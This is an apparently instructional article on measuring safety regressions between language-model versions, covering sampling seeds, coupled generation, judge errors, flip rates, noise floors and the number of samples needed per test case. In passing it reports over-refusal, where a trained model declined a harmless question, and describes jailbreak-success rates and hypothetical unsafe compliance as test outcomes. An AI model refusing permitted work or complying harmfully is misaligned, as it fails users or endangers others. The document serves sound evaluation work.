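A seed fixes the random draws, so the same seed should reproduce the same answer even at a high temperature, if the model, settings and arithmetic are also the same. Commercial services don't guarantee this. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort" and says outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed, the request and an identifier for the server's configuration all match. The configuration may change a few times a year. Microsoft, which offers the same setting, warns that requests with a higher limit on answer length are generally less reproducible. This fits the mechanism above, because a longer answer has more near-ties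 at which a rounding difference can change the outcome.

Even a perfectly reliable seed would only make one draw repeatable. If a case has an unsafe rate of 40% and the chosen seed gives a safe answer, running the case 100 times with that seed gives 100 safe answers and no more information than running it once. To estimate the unsafe rate, the evaluator has to change the seed each time.

Giving both versions the same seed may not cancel out the luck, depending on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, so a remaining difference does not necessarily come from the update. One common method lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token on which the random number lands. If an update makes a token near the start of the line slightly more likely, every later token shifts along, and the same random number may land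 on a different one. Once the two versions pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and the remaining random numbers no longer have comparable effects.

### Coupled token generation

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a more effective way to share randomness between models. At each step, the software draws a separate random number Uₜ for every token t in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. It then picks the token with the largest value of log pₜ + Uₜ, where pₜ is the token's probability. This selects each token with probability exactly pₜ. In coupled generation, both models use the same set of Uₜ.

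This helps because each random number belongs to a particular token rather than to a position on a line. If an update makes "Sure" more likely and every other token less likely, any draw that gave "Sure" before will still give it, and some draws that gave "Sorry" will now give "Sure".

Corvelo Benz and colleagues calculate the chance of each flip for a case with only two possible one-token answers, one safe and one unsafe. Suppose the unsafe rate goes from q₀ to q₁, where q₁ ≥ q₀. With independent draws, the chance of a safe-to-unsafe flip is (1 − q₀)q₁, and the chance of an unsafe-to-safe flip is q₀(1 − q₁). With coupled draws, these chances become q₁ − q₀ and zero.

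| Unsafe rate, old to new | Independent: safe to unsafe | Independent: unsafe to safe | Coupled: safe to unsafe | Coupled: unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 10% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% to 51% | 26% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% to 40% | 38% | 3% | 35% | 0% |

In this idealized setting an unchanged case never flips, so sampling causes no false alarms. But coupling does not make a real regression easier to catch with one pair of answers. One coupled pair reveals the rise from 5% to 40% only 35% of the time, slightly less often than a pair of independent draws. An evaluator still has to repeat the pair with fresh random numbers to find the regression reliably, but can trust each flip that appears.

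Coupling doesn't change either version's unsafe rate, so the expected difference between them stays the same. It reduces the variance of the measured difference by twice the covariance between the two versions' results. The gain is largest when the versions are nearly the same. By the same formulas, an evaluator could measure a rise from 10% to 12% equally precisely with about 90% fewer samples, but would need only about 21% fewer for the rise from 5% to 40%, which is easier to detect anyway.

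Real answers contain many tokens, so the experiments matter more than the idealized case. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models of different sizes, and compressed copies of one of them, on multiple-choice questions. For the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models on college computer science, coupling the models by giving them the same random numbers produced an equally accurate comparison with 40% fewer samples. The saving reached 75% for more similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. They found similar results on mathematics and programming problems. On 500 open-ended questions, a judge model declared 24% more ties between the 8-billion-parameter model and its most faithful compressed copy when the two were coupled, which suggests that coupling also keeps some longer answers alike. None of these tests measured refusals or harmful compliance.

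The method is easy for a developer comparing two stages of the same model. If the stages share a vocabulary and use a suitable sampler, such as the standard one in PyTorch, a widely used software library, the developer only needs to run both with the same seed. An outside evaluator usually can't use the method because it requires access to the probability of each next token.

Simple coupling would not work for some releases, even inside Anthropic. The company introduced a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, with Claude Opus 4.7, so that version's tokens don't match those of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both use the newer tokenizer, but Opus 5 by default reasons before answering an unchanged request that Opus 4.8 answers directly. Opus 4.8 would then use the shared random numbers to generate its answer, while Opus 5 would use the same numbers to generate its reasoning.

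## How much of the flipping comes from the judge that labels the answers?

Some flips come from the judge, not the model. In Kadadekar's first batching study, human review confirmed only 17 of the 63 apparent flips. A judge may label the same text differently on a second reading or be consistently wrong about one kind of answer. Its developer may also update it between the two evaluations. Repeated sampling averages out random labelling errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent error or the effect of an update.

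### Random errors

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers unsafe, at random, and an evaluator tests 1,000 cases that both versions always answer safely. With one answer per case from each version, the evaluator should expect about 20 false safe-to-unsafe flips (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.02) and about 20 false unsafe-to-safe flips.

Random judge errors matter less on cases where the model's own answers vary. If a share q of a case's answers is unsafe and the judge mislabels 2% of both safe and unsafe answers, it labels a share r = 0.98q + 0.02(1 − q) of the answers unsafe. Two runs of an unchanged version then get different labels with probability 2r(1 − r).

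| True unsafe rate q | Any flip, perfect judge | Any flip, judge with 2% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| 30% | 42.0% | 42.6% |

In most safety tests, the model answers most cases safely every time, so even a good judge can cause most of the flips. If 950 of 1,000 cases are always safe and the other 50 have an unsafe rate of 30%, a perfect judge would record about 21 flips between two runs of an unchanged version, while a judge that mislabels 2% of answers would record about 59.

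Real judges vary about this much. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judge models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, three times per record at temperature zero. Two labels for the same record disagreed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.3% for the larger GPT-5.6-sol. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would give, because the sample deliberately included many ambiguous records.

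Average scores can hide this variation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, scored identical outputs three times, and the averages for most models barely changed.

If the evaluator takes 20 answers per case and the judge labels each once, both versions' measured unsafe rates on an always-safe case settle near 2%, and the difference between them near zero. But a rule that flags any case with at least one unsafe label wrongly flags more safe cases as the number of answers grows. At 20 answers, it would flag about a third of the always-safe cases.

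Rerunning the judge on the same answer is much less useful than collecting new answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked individual judge models repeatedly which of two answers was better. Their errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 across repeated votes, so a judge that was wrong once was usually wrong again on the same pair. One small judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five.

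### Consistent errors

Some judges flag many safe answers as unsafe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge with human labels on 855 pairs of answers. The judge caught 95% to 100% of the unsafe answers, but only 50% to 69% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence.

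Judges also disagree more about harm than about refusal. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* used two judges from different model families and found that over-refusal measurements were stable across them, but harmful compliance measurements differed substantially. Larsen's two judges also disagreed on about one answer in nine.

If a judge always mistakes a certain kind of safe answer for an unsafe one, it will mislabel 20 out of 20 such answers. More samples will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong rate.

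### Does a fixed judge's bias cancel?

An evaluator might accept a biased judge on the grounds that the same bias affects both versions and so cancels out in the comparison. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true unsafe rate is q, the measured rate is

r = TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q).

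If TPR and FPR are the same for both versions, the measured difference is (TPR − FPR) × (q₁ − q₀). An unchanged rate then shows no change on average, and a real regression looks somewhat smaller but keeps its direction. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a 10-point rise would appear as 8.8 points.

The argument fails when the judge's error rates differ between versions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that both produce unsafe answers 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it measures an unsafe rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. It must therefore flag 76% of unsafe answers and 16% of safe answers from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second.

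A new version that writes differently can cause this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier jailbreak research in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely. Two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often mislabeled its safe answers as harmful compliance, but rarely did so with other models.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured the distortion by asking six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist and counting unsupported claims with an automatic scorer. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.916 out of 1. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the user had prompted the model. Each of those rates comes from fewer than 40 answers.

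Crayton compared two prompts, and one seemed to produce 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than the other. When a separate model relabelled the same answers, the gap fell to 2.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The reference labels came from that model, not from people. Although Crayton compared prompts instead of model versions, the arithmetic is the same, and the example shows that a good overall score doesn't make a judge safe to use in a comparison.

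### When a policy change looks like a regression

OpenAI trained earlier models such as o3 either to comply with a request or to refuse it. For GPT-5, it switched to what it calls safe completions, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). GPT-5 can answer fully, give only general information that stays within the safety policy, or refuse and suggest an alternative. OpenAI also changed the main test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user was asking for advice or instructions to whether the answer would materially help someone do harm. For example, the policy allows a broad overview of commonly known methods when a user asks how car thieves work.

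Suppose the old version refuses that question and the new one gives the overview. Some tests would label the overview as compliance. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), for instance, counts substantive content that responds to a harmful request as compliance, even if partial. If the evaluator treats compliance as unsafe, and each version answers 20 times, the old version could get 0 unsafe labels and the new one 20. This would look like the clearest possible reversal, even though the new version had followed its policy every time.

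Labels based on an answer's content can give the opposite result. When Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI graded each answer against the company's content policy, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious requests. Human reviewers who had not seen the policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

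Some of these flips may still reflect real changes in the model's behaviour rather than labelling problems. In a controlled comparison of the two training methods, OpenAI found that safe completions caused a small but real regression on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though it judged the extra failures likely to be less severe.

A third label can help. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) separates safe partial compliance from refusal and full compliance, but its full-compliance label covers any complete answer, safe or not. It is clearer to ask the judge separately whether the model refused and whether the answer would help someone cause harm. The harm label then shows safety regressions, and the refusal label shows changes in over-refusal.

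### When the judge itself changes

Developers update judge models too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited how this affects essay scoring and preregistered the hypotheses and analysis. Twelve judge models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Change of judge | Average shift in score | Newer judge is |
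|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | stricter |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | stricter |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | stricter |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and stricter in the next, so an evaluator could not have predicted the direction. Sunkavalli also tested whether the two judges in each pair agreed equally well with human scores, to within 0.02 on a standard measure of agreement. None of the five pairs met that bound, although the result for Llama was inconclusive. Averaging repeated scores made them more consistent but did not correct the bias.

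The mechanism applies to safety labels, because a safe-or-unsafe label depends on a cutoff on a scale of severity. A stricter judge will move some answers across the cutoff even if their text hasn't changed. The effect may differ in size, though, because many essays have middling scores, whereas most answers to harmful requests are plain refusals, far from any cutoff. Also, all the judges ran on one commercial platform, so the audit can't separate changes to the models from changes to the software that served them.

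Yang and colleagues found much less change across four successive releases of another judge, MiniMax M2. None of nine tests between neighbouring releases showed a significant difference in accuracy, and the largest gap was 2.2 percentage points. But individual labels may have changed, because two judges can be equally accurate and make mistakes on different answers.

Editing the judge's instructions can flip labels, just as updating the model can. When Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a safety policy to the front without changing its meaning, one judge's labels flipped 9.1 percentage points more often than when it was rerun with the policy unchanged. With GPT-5.6-sol as the judge, such rewrites caused no extra flips. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of labels, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should.

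Revising an evaluator can reverse which system looks safer. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, rescored identical recordings of two robot-control models using the released and current versions of a benchmark's software. The released version gave the first and second models average safety costs of 6.4 and 3.9, respectively, and the current version gave them 1.1 and 15.3. The first model looked worse under the released version almost entirely because of a bug that recorded untouched objects as fallen and added the penalty only when the model completed its task. The second model looked worse under the current version mostly because its gripper touched obstacles more often. Jiang could separate the evaluator's effect from the models' behaviour only because the recordings could be rescored.

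### Correcting for known errors

If people label a sample of the same kind of answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate and correct for its errors. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit.

Suppose the limit on the true unsafe rate is 5%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. At a true rate of 5%, the judge flags 0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4% of answers, so the limit for the measured rate becomes 6.4%. The evaluator then lowers it to allow for chance in the judged sample and uncertainty about the TPR and FPR. With 10,000 judged answers and 1,000 human-labelled ones, of which 50 are unsafe, the model passes if the judge flags less than about 5.5%. A model with a true unsafe rate of 5% then has roughly a one in twenty chance of passing.

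In this example, the judge's 10,000 extra labels hardly help. A measured rate of 5.5% corresponds to a true rate of 4.0%, and with the 1,000 human labels alone, a model would pass if less than about 3.9% of them were unsafe. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the FPR, because nearly all the answers are safe and even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Feng and colleagues derive the general condition for a judge to improve on human labels alone, which becomes harder to meet as failures become rarer. Their method also assumes the same TPR and FPR for all answers. It certifies an average, so it can't identify which cases regressed.

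To compare two versions, the evaluator can estimate each version's true unsafe rate as (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which it states for the rate of correct answers. Each version needs its own estimates of TPR and FPR. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using one set for both can make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The risk is greatest with a weak judge, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR. An error of 2 points in the FPR changes the corrected rate by about 2 points when that difference is 0.88, but by 10 points when it is 0.2.

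### A working procedure

Before testing, the evaluator should freeze the judge, including its exact model version, instructions, settings and the code that reads its labels. *SomaliBench Eval* used a date-stamped version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero. The judge refused to label 34 of the 800 answers, so a person labelled them. An evaluator should plan for such refusals, since answers from a new version of the tested model might trigger more of them.

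A commercial judge model can't always be frozen. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit. The evaluator should therefore store every answer in full and, if the judge changes, use the new judge to relabel both versions' answers. Comparing old labels from one judge with new labels from another would mix the effect of changing the judge with the effect of updating the model being tested. Rescoring a small fixed set can reveal a change in the judge early. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift needed about 100.

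People should then read the flipped cases without knowing which version wrote which answer. OpenAI's human reviewers saw two unlabelled answers side by side in random order, and three to five people judged each comparison. For a regression check, reviewers also need the written safety policy so that they apply the same standard to both answers. Reviewers may still recognize the new version by its style, but blinding makes it harder for them to excuse a version they favour.

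Reviewers should also read a random sample of cases that did not flip, because the judge may have missed harmful content in the new version that it would have caught in the old one. The evaluator also needs random samples to estimate the judge's error rates, because mistakes are unusually common among flipped cases. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's positive labels for one prompt were correct in a deliberately difficult sample, compared with 96% in a balanced one.

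## What does a flip rate measure, and how much of it is noise?

With a frozen judge, an evaluator can run both versions once and count the flips. The usual summary is the negative flip rate, the share of cases that went from right to wrong or, in a safety test, from safe to unsafe. The measure comes from image classification, where an unchanged model normally gives a picture the same label every time, so a flip shows a real difference between two models. An unchanged language model also produces flips between runs, and the negative flip rate includes flips of this kind.

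### From photo labels to preference training

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the flip rate for updates such as a new version of photo software that mislabels pictures the old one got right. The researchers trained a small image classifier twice on the same data. The two models had error rates of 30.2% and 30.3%, but the second was wrong on 6.44% of images that the first had labelled correctly. Focal distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one, especially on examples the old one got right, cut this to 2.35%. Replacing each model with an average of 16 models cut it to 1.70%, but took about 16 times as much computation to run.

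Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language tasks. They upgraded BERT, an early language model, to a larger version on seven tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.1%, but 4.57% of answers went from right to wrong (negative flips). Distillation reduced that to 2.91%. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied updates that only add training data. They took a weighted average of the old and new models' parameters, which cut negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the gain in accuracy.

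In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured flips in much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The two models scored 72.7% and 72.9%, yet 10.27% of questions went from right to wrong. Extra training lowered this rate to 6.10% by pulling the new model towards the old one's predictions wherever the new model got the next token wrong.

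That is a 40% reduction, but accuracy also rose to 79.5%, and a model that makes fewer errors has less room for negative flips. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. This relative rate fell from 52% to 41%, or by about a fifth.

*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies training on human preferences, which developers use to make models safer and more helpful. It counts a negative flip whenever a judge rates the trained model's answer below the original model's. In one example, an over-refusal, the original model gave a good answer to "What are the toughest questions in the world?" and the trained model declined to answer directly. On CVALUES, a Chinese test of responsibility and safety, one common training method produced negative flips on 53.6% of prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.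 The paper's method reduced the rate to 28.0% by adding a training term that holds the model to its earlier behaviour on examples where it has started to do worse.

These later rates are far higher partly because the definition of a flip is broader. If an unchanged model answered the same prompt twice independently, the second answer would be worse than the first half the time, ignoring ties, so a count of worse answers includes a lot of noise. Echterhoff and colleagues had a similar problem with summaries, where they counted any drop in a word-overlap score as a negative flip. The rate from Llama 1 to Llama 2 was 49%, although the average score barely changed. Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would produce about the same rate.

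The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. For one pair of models on a general set of prompts, Zhu and colleagues report negative flip rates of 24.1%, 39.9% and 55.9% with three judges.

### A share of which cases?

Most of this work divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases. Sheng and Lu instead divide by the number of cases the old version got right. Their rate equals the first rate divided by the old version's accuracy, so the two are close when that accuracy is high and can be far apart when it is low. In the table, the first two rows use figures from Echterhoff and colleagues, and the last two use invented safety tests.

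| Comparison | Old version right or safe | Flips as a share of all cases | Flips as a share of cases the old version got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4% | 2.0% | 59% |
| Plain harmful requests | 98% | 2.0% | 2.04% |
| Difficult jailbreaks | 20% | 2.0% | 10% |

Phi 1.5 answered 30% of the mathematics questions correctly, far more than Phi 1. The 2.0% looks small and the 59% looks alarming only because Phi 1 had so few correct answers to lose. The choice of denominator matters a great deal on jailbreaks that often succeed, but hardly at all on plain harmful requests, which most models nearly always refuse.

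The second definition is also more sensitive to sampling randomness. Suppose a version has a 20% chance of resisting each jailbreak in a collection. If an evaluator runs the unchanged version twice, randomness alone will cause 80% of the jailbreaks it resisted in the first run to succeed in the second. Those flips make up 16% of all cases.

A rate based only on cases the old model got right also has a smaller denominator, so each flip changes it more. On one programming test of 164 problems, the old models in Sheng and Lu's five main comparisons solved between 43 and 125, and the updates produced 10 to 17 negative flips. One extra flip would change the rate by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of flips, the total number of cases and the number the old model got right.

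### How many flips chance alone produces

If q_old and q_new are a case's unsafe rates under the two versions, averaging the chance of a safe-to-unsafe flip over a whole suite gives

expected negative flip rate = average of (1 − q_old) × q_new.

If the update changed nothing, the expected rate of safe-to-unsafe flips is the average of q(1 − q). This is the noise floor for those flips, and it includes the judge's random errors because q does.

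In a hypothetical suite of 1,000 cases, most are always safe, some occasionally fail, and a few fail half the time.

| Number of cases | Unsafe rate q | Chance of a false safe-to-unsafe flip | Expected false flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 80 | 10% | 9% | 7.2 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | | | 12.2 |

An unchanged version will therefore show about 12 safe-to-unsafe flips between two runs on average. A case with flip probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of this count. These contributions add up to 10.3 for the suite, so the standard deviation is about 3.2, and most comparisons would show between 9 and 15 flips. The spread would be wider if something affected many cases at once, such as a change to the server.

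Suppose an update turns five of the always-safe cases into always-unsafe ones. These are the most extreme reversals possible, and all five will show up as flips in a single run. But the expected number of flips rises only from 12 to 17, and an unchanged version produces 17 or more about one time in ten. If the evaluator flagged any version with 19 or more flips, they would flag an unchanged version about 3% of the time and the version with five reversals only about a third of the time.

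Even that calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the noise floor exactly, and an ordinary safety report doesn't contain enough information to work it out. The average unsafe rate in this suite is 1.8%. With that average, the noise floor would be zero if 18 of the 1,000 cases always failed and the rest never did, but nearly 18 flips if every case failed 1.8% of the time. The average of q(1 − q) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of q between cases, where m is the average unsafe rate. For a given m, chance therefore produces fewer flips when the failures are concentrated in a few cases that nearly always fail.

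### The same-version test

The evaluator can measure the noise floor by running the suite twice on one unchanged version and counting the flips. Because chance produces flips in both directions equally often, half the total number of flips is a better estimate of the safe-to-unsafe floor than the safe-to-unsafe count alone. In the 1,000-case suite, using half the total lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 3.2 flips to about 2.

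*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* tested 14 commercial and open models twice on the same capability questions at temperature zero. Of the 221 scores that changed between the two runs, 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a nearly even split like this, whereas a lopsided split would suggest that something had changed between the runs, such as the service hosting the models.

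Programming questions accounted for 73 of the changes and mathematics questions for just one, although each task had 588 model-question pairs. An evaluator who used the noise floor from one kind of question for another could be wrong by a factor of dozens. For instance, a floor measured on general knowledge questions may be useless for a suite of jailbreaks.

A same-version test has to match the real comparison in its cases, temperature, system prompt, number of answers and time gap. If the old version's answers are six months old and the new version's are from this week, a same-version test that takes one afternoon will miss any flips caused by six months of changes to servers and software. The evaluator will then blame the new version for those flips. If the old version is still available, the evaluator can reproduce the gap by comparing its stored answers with fresh ones. An even better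 approach is to collect all the answers over the same few days, alternating between the versions and using the same servers for both.

The same-version test must also use the same judge or judges as the comparison between versions. Sunkavalli found that every judge update in the audit shifted the scores, so a test with one judge doesn't give the noise floor for a comparison that used two. The judge should also label both runs afresh, because reusing a stored label whenever two answers have identical text would hide the judge's own inconsistency.

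One pair of runs gives only a rough estimate, as the study of the 14 models acknowledges about its own figure, so the test is worth repeating. It is also worth running on both versions, because an update can change the amount of noise, as it did with GPT-3.5.

### What remains after subtracting the floor

If the comparison between the two versions shows 17 safe-to-unsafe flips and the same-version test gives a floor of 12, the evaluator can attribute about five flips to the update. But with a floor estimated from one separate pair of runs, the 95% interval is roughly five flips plus or minus seven or eight, which includes zero. More same-version runs would make the floor more precise, but most of the uncertainty comes from the single comparison between versions, so the evaluator would have to repeat that too.

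The result is also not quite a count of changed cases. Subtracting q_old(1 − q_old) from (1 − q_old)q_new leaves

(1 − q_old) × (q_new − q_old)

for each case, and the excess is the sum of these terms. Five cases that go from never failing to always failing add five flips, and so do ten cases that go from never failing to failing half the time. A rise in a case that was already unsafe most of the time adds very little.

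Improvements can hide reversals because they lower the expected number of safe-to-unsafe flips. Suppose the update reverses the five safe cases and also fixes the 20 that used to fail half the time. The reversals add five expected flips and the fixes remove five, so the total stays at 12.2, the same as if the model hadn't changed. However, the expected number of unsafe-to-safe flips rises from 12.2 to 17.2. An evaluator should therefore compare the counts in both directions with the floor.

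Subtraction also doesn't show which cases changed. In the example with 17 flips, about five are real and 12 are due to chance, but they all look the same because each consists of one safe answer and one unsafe answer. Finding the five real flips requires sampling repeated answers to each case.

### Flips that come from retraining

A flip can be a real change in the model but unrelated to what the developer meant to change, because training, like sampling, involves chance. Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models.

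*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the percentage of cases on which two models give different predictions. If an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, churn can be as low as 1%, when the new model only corrects mistakes, or as high as 19%, when it corrects all the old mistakes and makes new ones on 9% of cases. The paper calls the gains and losses that cancel out "unnecessary churn". Unnecessary churn annoys users and makes improvements harder to prove. In the best case, ten disagreements are enough to show that the new model is better, while in the worst case an evaluator would have to label almost 1,000.

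Two years later, *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) proposed a baseline for this. The predictions of two different versions should differ at least as much as those of two trainings of the same version. This baseline can be high. When Xie and colleagues retrained the smaller BERT, changing only the random seed, 4.31% of answers went from right to wrong, compared with 4.57% for the upgrade to the larger model. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which covers tasks with more complex outputs, changing only the seed produced negative flips on at least 1.55% of cases.

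The baseline should include flips in both directions, as Yan and colleagues' image classifiers show. Upgrading the small classifier to a larger one produced fewer negative flips than retraining the small one (4.89% against 6.44%), because the larger model made fewer mistakes overall. Adding the corrections, which follow from the error rates, brings the totals to about 14.2% for the upgrade and 12.8% for the retraining, so the upgrade changed only slightly more results than retraining did.

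Chance in training can also change how a model handles a whole type of case. Xie and colleagues tested whether models could still recognize a paraphrase after one word was replaced with a synonym. The smaller BERT passed every case, while the larger one failed 42% with one seed and an average of 77% over five seeds. On another test, which switched sentences between active and passive, the failure rate was 9% with one seed and averaged 58% over five. The cases in each test came from templates and were nearly alike, so a model tended to pass or fail almost all of them together. The same might happen with variants of a single jailbreak.

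Repeated sampling can't distinguish a flip caused by the training seed from one caused by the intended change. It would correctly confirm either as a regression, because the released model does behave worse on that case. The cause doesn't matter for a release decision, since users get the same behavior either way, but it matters when a developer wants to explain the regression. Blaming new training data would be a mistake if the old recipe with a new seed would have broken just as many cases. Retraining with another seed might also fix the case and break others.

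To find out, the developer has to train with the same recipe more than once and compare the results. Repeating a large model's entire training is rarely affordable, but repeating a short final stage, such as safety training, may be possible. Even one extra run can be useful. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trained models on resampled versions of chemistry data and ranked the cases by how much the models disagreed. On every chemistry dataset, this ranking was a better predictor of which answers would flip after retraining than a single model's own uncertainty, and it needed only one additional model.

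## How many answers per case are needed to believe a change?

To find out whether a case has changed, an evaluator takes K fresh answers to it from each version and compares how many are unsafe. With ten answers per version, the evaluator will miss a reversal from 10% to 60% unsafe about half the time. Detecting smaller regressions can take 30, 40 or even hundreds of answers.

### Fisher's exact test on one case

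Suppose the old version declines the chlorine question ten times out of ten, while the new version gives the recipe in four answers out of ten. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the update made no difference. In that case, the four unsafe answers would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20. There are 4,845 ways to choose four answers out of 20, and in 210 of them (4.3%) all four come from the new version. A two-sided test also counts the 210 ways in which all four come from the old version, so p = 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the new version gave five unsafe answers, p would fall to 0.033.

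The test requires more unsafe answers from the new version if the old version also gave some. If the old version gave one unsafe answer in ten, the new version must give seven in ten for p to fall below 0.05, and if the old version gave two, the new version must give eight.

A change cannot reach the threshold with fewer than four answers per version. With three, even a complete switch from all safe to all unsafe gives p = 0.10. With four, only a complete switch reaches the threshold. Cacioli recommends at least three samples per question as an improvement on single runs that takes little extra computation, and Larsen suggests similar numbers for finding a case's usual label, but three answers are too few to establish that a case has changed.

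An evaluator who decides before seeing the results to test only for deterioration can use the one-sided p-value, which is 0.043 for four unsafe answers against none.

Fisher's test is also cautious. With ten answers per version, it wrongly flags an unchanged case only 1.3% of the time if the case's unsafe rate is 50%, and about 0.1% of the time if the rate is 10%. Boschloo's test, a less cautious alternative, uses Fisher's p-value to rank how extreme each possible result is. It then calculates how often an unchanged case would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one, using the unsafe rate that makes such results most likely. For four unsafe answers against none, its two-sided p-value is 0.042. The evaluator has to choose the test in advance, because trying both and reporting the lower p-value would produce more false alarms.

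### How many answers different changes need

The table shows the power of the two-sided Fisher test (its chance of detecting a real change) at the 0.05 threshold.

| True change in unsafe rate | 10 answers per version | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 60% | 47% | 91% | 98.5% | over 99% |
| 2% to 30% | 12% | 62% | 81% | 94% |
| 0% to 20% | 3% | 37% | 57% | 84% |

Ten answers per version will rarely detect a rise in the unsafe rate from 0% to 20%, because the new version would give two unsafe answers on average and the test requires five. But the requirement hardly grows with K, the number of answers per version. If the old version gave no unsafe answers, the test requires five from the new version at K = 20 and six at K = 30 or more. With 40 answers, a version with an unsafe rate of 20% gives eight unsafe answers on average, so it usually meets the requirement.

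By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants 80% power to detect rarer failures needs about 160 answers per version for a rise from 0% to 5%, and about 800 for a rise from 0% to 1%. Small differences between two nonzero rates take even more answers to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 3,679 trials per model, even with a one-sided test. Kaur's trials are different prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated answers to one prompt.

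Broadwater reports that estimated failure rates settle after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but this finding comes from curves that average over many prompts. The estimate for a single prompt needs many more answers to settle than the average does. For a case with an unsafe rate of 10%, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the true rate) is still 6.7 percentage points after 20 answers and 4.2 after 50.

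All these figures assume that the answers are independent and the unsafe rate stays constant during the test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, warn that a provider's caching, or gradual changes in its serving software, would violate these assumptions. If a cache returned one stored answer ten times, the evaluator would count it as ten answers, and Fisher's test could give a tiny p-value for a single flip.

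### What ten safe answers rule out

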